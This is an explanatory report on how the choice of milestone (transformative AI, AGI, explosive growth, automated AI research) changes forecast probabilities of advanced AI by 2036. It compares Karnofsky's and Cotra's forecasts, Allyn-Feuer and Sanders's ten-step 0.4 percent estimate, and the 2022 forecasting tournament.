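# How milestone definitions change estimated probabilities of advanced AI by the mid-2030s

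## The four kinds of milestone and how they relate

A forecast of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of when some event, called the milestone, will happen, or of how probable it is by a given year. Forecasters have chosen very different milestones: AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, AI that outperforms human professionals, AI that takes over the research behind better AI, and a world economy growing about ten times faster than today's. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement about dates to these differences. They add that people who share a definition still disagree widely.

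Estimated probabilities can depend heavily on the choice of milestone, even within one group of forecasters. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. In the combined forecast, the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers reached ten percent in 2027, but the chance that they could do every occupation better and more cheaply did not reach ten percent until 2037. Although the two descriptions are nearly identical, the forecast for 2036 is well above ten percent for tasks and still slightly below it for occupations.

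### Four families of milestone

Impact milestones concern what AI does to the world, whatever the AI itself is like. The best known is transformative AI (TAI). Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Because that wording leaves a lot to judgment, he added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

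- It can do, without human help, all the scientific work behind a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly human cost.
- It is itself the main driver, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

In a later note, Open Philanthropy stressed how extreme a change it meant by "transformative AI." According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, some writers set a much lower bar and apply the label to changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine.

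Ability milestones are defined by how AI compares with human workers or performs on tests. They include artificial general intelligence (AGI) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), terms that, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, direct attention to systems that are human-like or very general. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a precise definition of AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses for its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five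 times the equivalent human labor. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues uses two ability milestones, HLMI for every task and full automation of labor (FAOL) for every occupation.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, uses a thought experiment to define the full automation of AI research. AI has reached this milestone if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. Cotra concedes that the 25 percent is arbitrary. She also warns that changing the definition can "easily double or triple" the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

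Growth milestones have the simplest definition. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. Output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. At 30 percent, it would double in under three. In the data Davidson used, yearly growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so 30 percent would be another tenfold increase. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, still use this threshold and contrast it with the view of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US output over ten years.

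A milestone's label can suggest one kind of milestone while its definition belongs to another. Davidson notes that Cotra's 2020 report used "transformative AI" to mean AI that drives economic growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year. The report's probabilities are therefore growth forecasts, even though the label suggests an impact milestone.

### When one milestone requires another

Comparing probabilities across milestones takes one rule. If milestone B cannot happen unless milestone A has happened, then B cannot be more probable than A by the same date. Write P(A) for the probability of A by that date, and P(B | A) for the conditional probability of B, meaning its probability on the assumption that A happens. Then

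P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Since P(B | A) is at most 1, P(B) is at most P(A). B therefore cannot reach a probability of 10% or 50% in an earlier year than A does.

In a blog post for Coefficient Giving, Davidson put the probability that human-level AI arrives early enough for economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100 at more than 30 percent. If it does arrive in time, he gave explosive growth a chance of more than one third. Multiplying the two gives his overall estimate of at least ten percent for AI-driven explosive growth this century. So for the same forecaster and deadline, the ability milestone is roughly three times as probable as the growth milestone.

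The rule also applies within a single definition, where adding a requirement can lower the probability but never raise it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI includes both a performance threshold and a cost cap, so AGI in that sense is at most as probable as a system that meets the threshold regardless of cost. Adding an alternative way to meet a definition has the opposite effect. Karnofsky's longer definition of TAI can be met in any of three ways, so TAI in that sense is at least as probable as the most likely of the three. He wrote that the large number of possible paths was important to his view of the timing.

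Cotra's newsletter contains a clean chain of this kind. She separates three stages in the automation of any sector:

- *Adequacy* arrives when removing all the humans would no longer stop output altogether.
- *Parity* arrives when removing the AI systems would hurt output more than removing the humans would.
- *Supremacy* arrives when removing the humans would raise output.

Supremacy implies parity, and parity implies adequacy. Parity means that losing the humans would cause a smaller loss than losing the machines. Since no loss can exceed 100 percent, the loss from removing the humans must be below 100 percent, which is all adequacy requires. A forecaster who gave parity in AI research a higher probability than adequacy by the same year would be making a logical error.

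If the same people answer both questions and each of them follows the rule, the group's mean and median follow it too. Real answers sometimes break the rule, as in the 2023 survey, which gives full automation of labor a lower probability than HLMI. Full automation should be at least as probable by any date, because a set of machines that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

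### Why the families do not form a ladder

The rule puts two milestones in order only where one really does require the other. Across the four families that is seldom strictly true.

AI could have a vast impact without being general. Karnofsky gives the example of systems that read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments. Such systems could speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did while remaining poor at much else. Machines that interpret huge amounts of information with little human labor might also count as transformative if they led to a leap in surveillance. He therefore considered TAI mostly a less restrictive term than AGI. He did not claim strict implication even between his own two definitions of TAI, only that whatever met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter.

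A general system could also exist without fast growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires that the system be for sale, but not that many people buy it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) lists the intensity of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production among the open questions about whether growth would follow. Davidson considers the related objection that a few tasks resistant to automation could hold back everything else. If making a product takes both software and a manual step that machines cannot do, the manual step limits output even when software is unlimited. He also discusses diminishing returns to research and the fact that 30 percent growth is far above any on record, but he still found explosive growth plausible.

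Time lags also separate the milestones. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. AI may spread faster, since companies can distribute software almost instantly. Even so, Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct.

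AI could also transform the world without fast growth, as a reader argued in a comment on a 2021 post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. Even if the world economy grew by only 1 percent a year for another 150 years, AI could still bring about a qualitatively different future, including a lasting change in the values that govern it. Output would multiply about four and a half times over those 150 years, compared with under six years at 30 percent growth. A growth threshold therefore leaves out some of the futures that worry people most. Davidson's threshold, read literally, could also be met without AI, since only the AI-driven version of explosive growth requires it.

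Automated AI research has no fixed place in the order. It needs no robots or customers and could happen inside a single company. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI without automating AI research, even though AI research is a mainly non-physical occupation, because the definition lets the system fall short on a tenth of the tasks. If progress depends on those tasks, firing the staff could still slow the leading company by more than 25 percent.

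Forecasters who model the path to advanced AI tend to set their own order of milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an Automated Coder, which replaces a project's whole coding staff. Next comes a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all the project's human researchers obsolete, and then an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding is part of AI research, so the inclusion rule applies by definition to the step from coder to researcher. The later step to general ability depends on the model. The *AI Futures Model* describes its translation from research skill to general skill as very rough.

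### What else varies under one label

Two forecasts can use the same label for the same kind of milestone and still be about different events, because their resolution criteria (the written rules for judging whether and when a milestone has happened) differ on several points.

- Physical work may or may not count. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves it out, while "every task" in the 2023 survey takes it in. The forecasting website Metaculus includes robotic manipulation among the four conditions of its AGI question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls that question too strict for this reason, because robotics lags behind. The same review also finds it too loose, since a system could pass without being able to pursue long projects or produce new scientific insights.
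- Cost limits differ. A system that did a professional's work at twice the professional's wage would satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's cap and fail the survey's "more cheaply". Cotra's test for AI research has no explicit cap at all.
- Some milestones need only be feasible, and others need a product or actual use. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both of their milestones. Readers miss this easily: Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents may have read it the same way.
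- One system may have to do everything, or many may share the work. The Forecasting Research Institute wants a single system that covers every non-physical occupation. Full automation of labor is complete once somebody could build a machine for each occupation, however many different machines that takes.
- The human yardstick moves. HLMI in the 2023 survey means beating human workers at every task. In an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, as Karnofsky quotes it, HLMI meant doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The Forecasting Research Institute uses the 90th-percentile professional in its main definition, while a footnote in the same post speaks of top human performance.
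- Background assumptions may apply to one question and not to its neighbor. The HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The question about full automation of labor did not, so a respondent who feared a war or a collapse in research had reason to give it a lower probability.
- Somebody has to decide that the event has happened. Karnofsky left this to each person's own judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question turns on whether more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists.

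People already disagree over that last point. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, met this definition. Cotra considered the same definition and model and rejected his claim in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026.

When a panel decides whether a milestone has been reached, forecasters may be predicting the panelists' opinions. In an early round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" scenario. That is an expected share of votes, not a 23 percent probability that rapid progress occurs. After criticism, the institute reworded its report to distinguish the two, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*.

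### From a date to a probability by 2036

Many forecasts are given as dates, which a reader has to convert to get a probability by 2036. A median date is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50 percent chance. A median later than 2036 therefore means the probability by 2036 is below 50 percent, but it doesn't show how far below. A median of 2047, for example, is compatible with 5 percent by 2036 and also with 40 percent. To tell whether the probability is at least 10 percent, a reader needs the 10th percentile, the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 10 percent chance. If that year is 2036 or earlier, the probability by 2036 is at least 10 percent.

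Guessing one percentile from another is risky because the distributions are often lopsided. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave full automation of coding a 10th percentile in mid-2027, a median in mid-2032 and a 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) advises against reducing a survey to its median year for much the same reason, and recommends giving at least two points on the distribution.

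Conditional forecasts need one more step. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median forecast put a 25 percent chance on its happening by 2039 and 50 percent by 2050. To remove the assumption, multiply:

- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20 percent
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40 percent

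So the year by which the experts give AGI an even chance falls between 2050, which the institute reports as the median, and 2065. The panel's conditional figure of 75 percent by 2065 works out to an unconditional 60 percent. These products are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate sets of answers.

The published figures show only that the experts' probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is at most 20 percent. If that 20 percent were spread evenly from the spring 2026 survey to the end of 2039, about 15 percent would fall before the end of 2036. If the experts see little chance of AGI before the mid-2030s, the figure could be below 10 percent.

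A group's probability also depends on how its members' answers are combined. In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and took the mean of the curves. The mean and the median are both fair summaries, but they can differ widely here. Adamczewski reports the raw answers of respondents who were asked for the probability of full automation of labor within 20 years (by 2043). The mean was 12.3 percent and the median 2 percent, because most people gave very low numbers and a minority gave high ones.

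A floor claim gives a minimum for a probability, but no estimate of how much higher it might be. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036, at ten percent or more.

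## Over ten percent by 2036 and under one percent by 2043: two forecasts of different things

In 2016, Karnofsky first gave transformative AI at least a ten percent chance by 2036. In 2021, his *Forecasting transformative AI* gave a different milestone more than a ten percent chance by the same year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gave what it called transformative AGI a 0.4 percent chance. The 2021 and 2023 forecasts are about different events, though the forecasters also disagree about the technology. If the events were the same, the forecasts would be more than 25-fold apart, even though the 2023 forecast has the later deadline and extra time can only raise a probability.

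### PASTA, and how much of it is enough

Karnofsky used the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. His forecast covers "something PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative AI, even if it falls short of full PASTA. He now defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a new, qualitatively different future. He gave this about a 50 percent chance by 2060 and about a two-in-three chance by 2100.

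The word "enough" is open to interpretation. Suppose AI systems at a drug company chose every experiment and interpreted every result, and research there ran several times faster. One judge might call the systems PASTA-like enough, while another might disagree because human technicians still handled the samples. The forecast also sets no limit on what the systems may cost and no minimum for how widely people must use them.

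In the same post, Karnofsky saw at least a 50 percent chance that, if transformative AI arrives, humans would soon afterward stop being the main force in world events. Assuming this also holds for an arrival by 2036, his ten percent floor for arrival implies a floor of 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05, or five percent, for the stricter milestone of both events happening. His actual probability for both could be higher.

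Karnofsky also compared his number with an estimate that deliberately ignores almost everything about how AI works. It predicts the chance of success in the next few years from how long people have tried to build AGI, and how much effort they have put in, without succeeding. The method extends an old puzzle about how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. The best guess for AGI by 2036 was 8 percent, within a range of 1 to 18 percent. Since he took AGI to include PASTA, PASTA must be at least as probable as AGI, so 8 percent for AGI is compatible with more than ten percent for PASTA.

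He wrote that two centuries of steady economic growth made him especially skeptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. One projection he cited extends the much longer history of accelerating growth and reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. That is after his deadline, but AI could automate research some years before the effect appeared in growth figures.

### Cotra's two answers for the mid-2030s

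Ajeya Cotra's figure from the same period was close to Karnofsky's. She gave transformative AI a 12 to 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of 2055 and a 70 to 80 percent chance this century. Her milestone was probably stricter than his, since her 2020 report tied the term to very fast economic growth.

A reader asked her why forecasters on Metaculus had a median of 2035 for general AI, twenty years before hers. She answered that part of the reason was probably their weaker definition, which a system could meet by passing a short list of tests. She considered 2035 a reasonable median under that definition and said her own might be even earlier.

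For nearly the same date, Cotra gave roughly 50 percent or more to one milestone and 12 to 15 percent to another. Her beliefs about the technology were the same in both answers, so the difference of at least three to one comes from the definitions. Both answers are above ten percent, but she would have agreed with a claim of "at least 20 percent by 2036" only under the first definition.

Changing a technical assumption could move Cotra's median date almost as far as changing the definition. Some people with earlier forecasts thought that a greatly enlarged GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, would already be transformative. Cotra said that adding this hypothesis to her model without changing her other assumptions would give a median of 2040, which is 15 years earlier for the same milestone. Her medians for the two definitions were at least 20 years apart.

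### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote their essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was co-chief executive in 2021. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, a former semiconductor researcher, was an engineer at OpenAI. The contest loosely defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less.

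They read this as requiring systems that exist and work at large scale by January 1, 2043. They set "human cost" at $25 an hour, which must cover the robot body and a share of the training bill. This is a generous cap, since about 90 percent of the world's workers earn less.

Their list of developments that would not count shows how demanding their definition is. It includes self-driving vehicles taking over every driving job, and AI systems as intelligent as humans that advise governments and write well-cited scientific papers but need outsized computing resources to run. A forecaster using Karnofsky's milestone might well accept those paper-writing systems as PASTA-like enough.

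Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the path to their milestone into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed. The last column of the table compares these steps with the requirements for AI that only has to speed up research.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Does PASTA-like AI require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | Yes, or something close |
| Training faster than humans learn | 40% | Only for research skills |
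| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | No, a looser cap would do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Only if machines must do the lab work |
| Chips and power at massive scale | 46% | At a much smaller scale |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Yes |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Yes |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Yes |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Yes |
| No derailment by a depression | 95% | Yes |

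The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4 percent. The first five alone multiply to about 1.1 percent, and the other five, for avoiding derailment, to about 38 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged the chances of inventing the algorithms by the record on easier problems. Programmers had spent a decade trying to simulate a worm with 302 neurons and could not make it crawl or eat. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because software would overtake them within five years, or perhaps ten. But in 2022 the world had a shortage of radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still gave this step better than even odds because of rapid progress in other areas.

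Their training step depends on how much time remains before 2043. Humans learn skilled work by acting, seeing what happens and trying again, which takes them 20 to 30 years. Faster computers do not shorten the wait for real-world results. An AI chef that adjusts the recipe after each soufflé cannot make a hundred much faster than a human can. If the right algorithms and hardware came only in the late 2030s, developers would have little time to train systems for every job. They would need some shortcut, such as realistic simulations, huge recordings of people at work, or many copies that learn in parallel and pool their experience.

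The least likely step is getting the cost down to $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations a second. That much computing would cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware, so reaching $25 takes an improvement of nearly five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They expected better hardware to provide at most about two of these within 15 years. The rest would have to come from software that needs around a thousandth of the brain's computation. They were very unsure how much computation an AGI would need, and combining that uncertainty with the hardware forecast gave them a 16 percent chance of meeting the cost target.

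Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allotted $10 of the $25 an hour to a robot's body, so a body that lasts 20,000 hours could cost up to $200,000. If machines did a tenth of the world's work, and most of that work required a body, factories would have to make about 40 million robots a year. They thought the price was achievable and worried more about the quantity. This machine workforce and its training would also need between 300,000 and one billion wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. In early 2023, Nvidia's AI chips used roughly 20,000 wafers a year, and new chip factories take three to five years to build.

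The derailment steps cover events that would delay the milestone past the deadline, even if it were still reached later. Governments might step in as people came to fear for their jobs. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan could shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. An expensive but superintelligent AI might advise its makers to slow down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a depression at 10 percent over 20 years and assumed that half of such events would cause enough delay to miss the deadline, which gives a 95 percent chance of avoiding derailment by a depression.

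### What remains when the milestone is looser

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to set any step they considered unnecessary to 100 percent, and they named robots as an example. Automating research may not require robots, since people can do the physical lab work, and it also gives reasons to treat the cost and chip steps the same way. A system that does a top scientist's job can be worth far more than $25 an hour, and a research workforce can be much smaller than the hundreds of millions of workers assumed in the chip estimate.

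Removing steps one after another from the chain, and leaving the other numbers alone, gives these probabilities by 2043:

- without robots: 0.7 percent
- without robots or the $25 cap: 4.2 percent
- without robots, the cap or the massive build-up of chips and power: 9.0 percent
- without any of those or the training step: 22.6 percent

The third result is 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.377 and the fourth is 0.60 × 0.377, where 0.377 is the chance of avoiding every derailment. None of these products appears in the essay. One of its readers got the same rounded figures of 4 and 9 percent by arguing instead that an AGI could threaten humanity's existence without being cheap or having a body.

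Removing a step entirely probably goes too far. AI scientists that cost $1 million an hour would do little to speed up research, so PASTA needs a cost limit, even if it is well above $25 an hour. PASTA also needs some chips, and a strict reading of "all of the human activities" would restore the requirement for robots, because those activities include experiments.

The deadlines, 2036 and 2043, also differ. If arrival were equally likely at any moment between mid-2023 and the start of 2043, about 69 percent of the probability would fall before the end of 2036. That would reduce the estimate with the training step from 9.0 percent to 6, and the estimate without it from 22.6 percent to 16. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected any arrival to come late in the period, so their own figures for 2036 would be lower. Whether their beliefs about technology contradict Karnofsky's ten percent floor therefore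 depends heavily on the training step, since their probability by 2036 is clearly below ten percent with the step included but could be on either side without it.

When a critic pressed him on the definition, Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have forecast higher probabilities for a looser one, such as AI as smart as humans or AI that raises world output by more than 100 percent. He did not say how much higher. In another reply, he called AGI by 2043 much more likely than transformative AGI by then.

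### The case against multiplying

Critics objected that the chain demands too many separate successes, because a success in one area can often make up for a failure in another. For example, better algorithms need fewer chips, and a more capable AI can manage with a clumsier robot. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are above average. The chance for the sum is one half, but the chance for all five is one half to the fifth power, or about 3 percent.

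Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew the danger and cited a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump even odds at each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, which multiplied to a 2 percent chance. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than he first looked, so his odds at the sixth should be better than even.

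In their defense, they said that their steps don't depend on a particular kind of algorithm and that each estimate already assumes success at the earlier steps. They chose 46 percent for chips, for instance, by supposing a world that builds factories far faster than today's. They also ran the chain for 2100, got 41 percent, and offered this as evidence that the method can produce high numbers. It shows that multiplying ten probabilities need not give a result near zero. But the same two people chose the probabilities for 2100, so the result doesn't show whether they allowed enough for earlier successes when they chose those for 2043.

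Sanders conceded some points. A critic noted that if chip production had expanded massively, a smaller share of it would probably be in Taiwan, and an invasion would do less damage. Sanders called this a great criticism and said that their estimate might depend too much on where factories were in 2023.

The same critic pointed out that the chain includes surprises that slow AI down but none that speed it up. He suggested three: an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive AI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5 percent chance of putting the world back on schedule, the total would rise from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. Even at 1 percent each, it would be about 3 percent. Sanders agreed that they had not given these scenarios explicit probabilities and said it would be very reasonable to do so. This concession is serious because fairly small additions can multiply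 the headline figure many times without any change to the milestone.

A more technical objection concerned the brain estimate. If driving uses even 1 percent of a human brain, the estimate implies that driving takes at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, yet self-driving cars run on about 10<sup>14</sup>. Sanders found this an excellent argument but resisted it because, he said, the cars still handled new cities and odd situations badly, and those abilities might be what requires the computing power. He thought lowering the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the cost step. With the other nine steps unchanged, the total would still be under 1 percent.

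One critic objected to the milestone itself because he expected AI to transform the world well before it matched humans at everything. He argued that machines will always lag at some tasks, as humans do at others, and that what counts is the overall economic effect. AI that automated research and development could help build the robots, chips and algorithms that the later steps require.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied with historical examples. Steam engines helped miners dig the coal that fueled more steam engines, but growth in British output per person never exceeded 1 percent a year in the 1700s. Computers help engineers design better computers, yet progress in chips has shown no sudden jump. Sanders added that if AI did half the work at a laboratory with 400 employees, the staff could do the work of 800, which he considered great but not path-breaking. He also said that millions of smart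 people don't work on AI because nobody is willing to pay them to do it. A reader answered that an AI worker at a human wage would still be a much better hire, since it could work around the clock and its employer could copy it. Sanders and his main critic agreed that they disagreed most about how fast AI would improve itself.

### How much is definition

The contest allows a rare comparison of forecasts under the same written definition, because its judges had given their own probabilities for AGI, as the contest defined it, by 2043. Those probabilities ranged from about 10 to about 45 percent, which is 25 to more than 100 times the probability Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave.

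Part of that difference may still come from how people read the definition. It requires AI that people *can* train affordably, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required deployment at scale. Dropping the step on chips and power, which is there mostly because of that deployment requirement, raises their figure to only 0.9 percent. The most cautious judge's estimate was still more than ten times higher, so most of the difference seems to come from disagreement about the technology.

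Deleting steps changes the milestone but keeps the views about technology fixed. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, moving from a cheap, embodied, mass-produced workforce to automated research raises the probability from 0.4 to about 9 percent, also a more than twentyfold difference. The gap between their forecast and Karnofsky's ten percent cannot be divided into a share for definition and a share for technology, because the effect of each depends on the other. Somebody who thinks cheap computing, robots and chips will follow quickly once the algorithms exist gives those steps probabilities near 100 percent, so deleting them changes little. The definition has such a large effect on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate because they expect those steps to be hard.

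Karnofsky made his forecast before ChatGPT existed, and the evidence behind the 0.4 percent forecast ends in the spring of 2023, when GPT-4 was new. Cotra has since defined narrower milestones for automating AI research. In the discussion after the essay, Sanders guessed, without much thought, that transformative AGI had about a 3 percent chance of arriving by 2053. He said it would fit his expectations if self-driving taxis operated across the United States by 2030 but remained rare elsewhere. He would have a strong reason to raise his forecast if they expanded rapidly into all countries and quickly learned new signs and rules.

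## The 2022 forecasting tournament: tests, labor replacement and 15 percent growth

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, spent four months forecasting threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some of the experts specialized in AI, and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Participants answered questions about several kinds of advanced AI, so readers can compare forecasts for different milestones from much the same group of people. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) collects their answers on when advanced AI will arrive.

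Participants worked in teams and explained their forecasts in writing, and they could win prizes for good explanations. The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so for distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. The forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute sent participants a follow-up survey without rewards or teamwork.

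Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither camp materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive did move closer together, while those of the few AI specialists who answered these questions moved further apart.

### The wording of the four milestones

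- **Four tests.** Forecasters gave the year in which a single "unified" AI system that meets four criteria would first be publicly known. It must "reliably pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test", a conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It needs "high competency at answering questions across diverse fields of expertise" and "high competency on interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark", a collection of programming exercises. It must also learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.
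- **Bostrom's judgment.** Under the title "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI", forecasters gave the probability that Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would do so by 2030, 2050 and 2100.
- **Labor replacement.** The follow-up survey defined AGI as "any scenario in which cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor". Respondents could also count a scenario in which AI systems power "a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)".
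- **Growth above 15 percent.** The survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which a year's "global real GDP" is more than 115 percent of "the highest GDP reported in any full prior year".

A system could meet all four test criteria without a body and regardless of its running cost. Labor replacement requires cheap machines, including capable robots, since human labor includes plumbing and nursing. But that definition also accepts a comparably profound transformation, which makes it easier to meet, much as Karnofsky's extra routes did for his.

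Growth of 15 percent a year would double the world economy in about five years. This rate is half of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, and like his threshold, it includes growth that AI did not cause. A rebound from a crash would usually not count, because output is compared with its earlier peak. If output fell by 20 percent and then rose by 18 percent, it would still be below that peak.

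The median superforecaster gave about a 75 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so forecasters presumably estimated whether AGI would exist by his standards, even if he were no longer alive to judge it.

### Above ten percent for AGI, below it for growth

The survey allows the cleanest comparison because the same 78 superforecasters estimated the probability of both milestones by 2070. Their median was 13 percent for labor-replacing AGI and 3.8 percent for growth above 15 percent. A claim of "at least ten percent by 2070" is therefore consistent with their forecast for AGI but not for growth.

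The experts' median probabilities were 25 percent for AGI and 16 percent for growth. Among the 23 AI specialists in that group, the medians were 20 and 15 percent.

If such growth could come only from labor-replacing AI, dividing one figure by the other would give a rough probability of fast growth on the assumption that this AI arrives by 2070:

- superforecasters: 3.8 / 13 = 0.29
- all experts: 16 / 25 = 0.64
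- AI specialists: 15 / 20 = 0.75

Superforecasters thus doubted that 15 percent growth would follow AGI before the deadline, while experts thought it more likely than not. The ratios are approximate because they divide one median by another. They also include cases in which AGI arrives in the late 2060s, leaving too little time for growth to reach 15 percent. Economists have proposed other reasons why growth might stay well below that level despite capable machines, including tasks that resist automation.

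The superforecasters also disagreed widely around their median of 13 percent. Hadshar reports that about 26 percent of them put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50 percent or more. Those forecasts alone add at least 13 points to the group's mean (0.26 × 50). The other 24 percent in the upper half gave at least the median, which adds another 3 points. The mean was therefore at least 16 percent.

### What the answers imply for 2036

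None of these questions had a deadline of 2036, so any figure for that year is an interpolation. For the four tests, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90 percent interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median date was 2046, with a 90 percent interval from 2029 to 2097. The typical forecaster in each group gave the event a 5 percent chance of happening by the start of that group's interval.

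The table's figures for the tests and for Bostrom's judgment are linear interpolations between the two nearest stated points. The figures for labor replacement and growth come from spreading the probability of each by 2070 evenly over the 48 years from the start of 2023, which puts 14/48 of it, or 29 percent, in the years up to the end of 2036.

| Milestone | Superforecasters' answers | By 2036, interpolated | Experts' answers | By 2036, interpolated |
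|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tests | 5% by 2035, 50% by 2060 | 7% | 5% by 2029, 50% by 2046 | 24% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 | 7% | 3% by 2030, 45.5% by 2050 | 16% |
| Labor-replacing AGI | 13% by 2070 | 4% | 25% by 2070 | 7% |
| Growth above 15% | 3.8% by 2070 | 1% | 16% by 2070 | 5% |

Some of these figures depend much less on interpolation than others. The superforecasters gave 3.8 percent for growth by 2070, and their probability for 2036 cannot be higher, so it is below ten percent under any interpolation. Their figure for the tests is also fairly secure, because they gave 5 percent for 2035, only one year earlier. Linear interpolation puts that figure above ten percent in 2038, so a deadline two years later would make their forecast for the tests consistent with a probability of at least ten percent.

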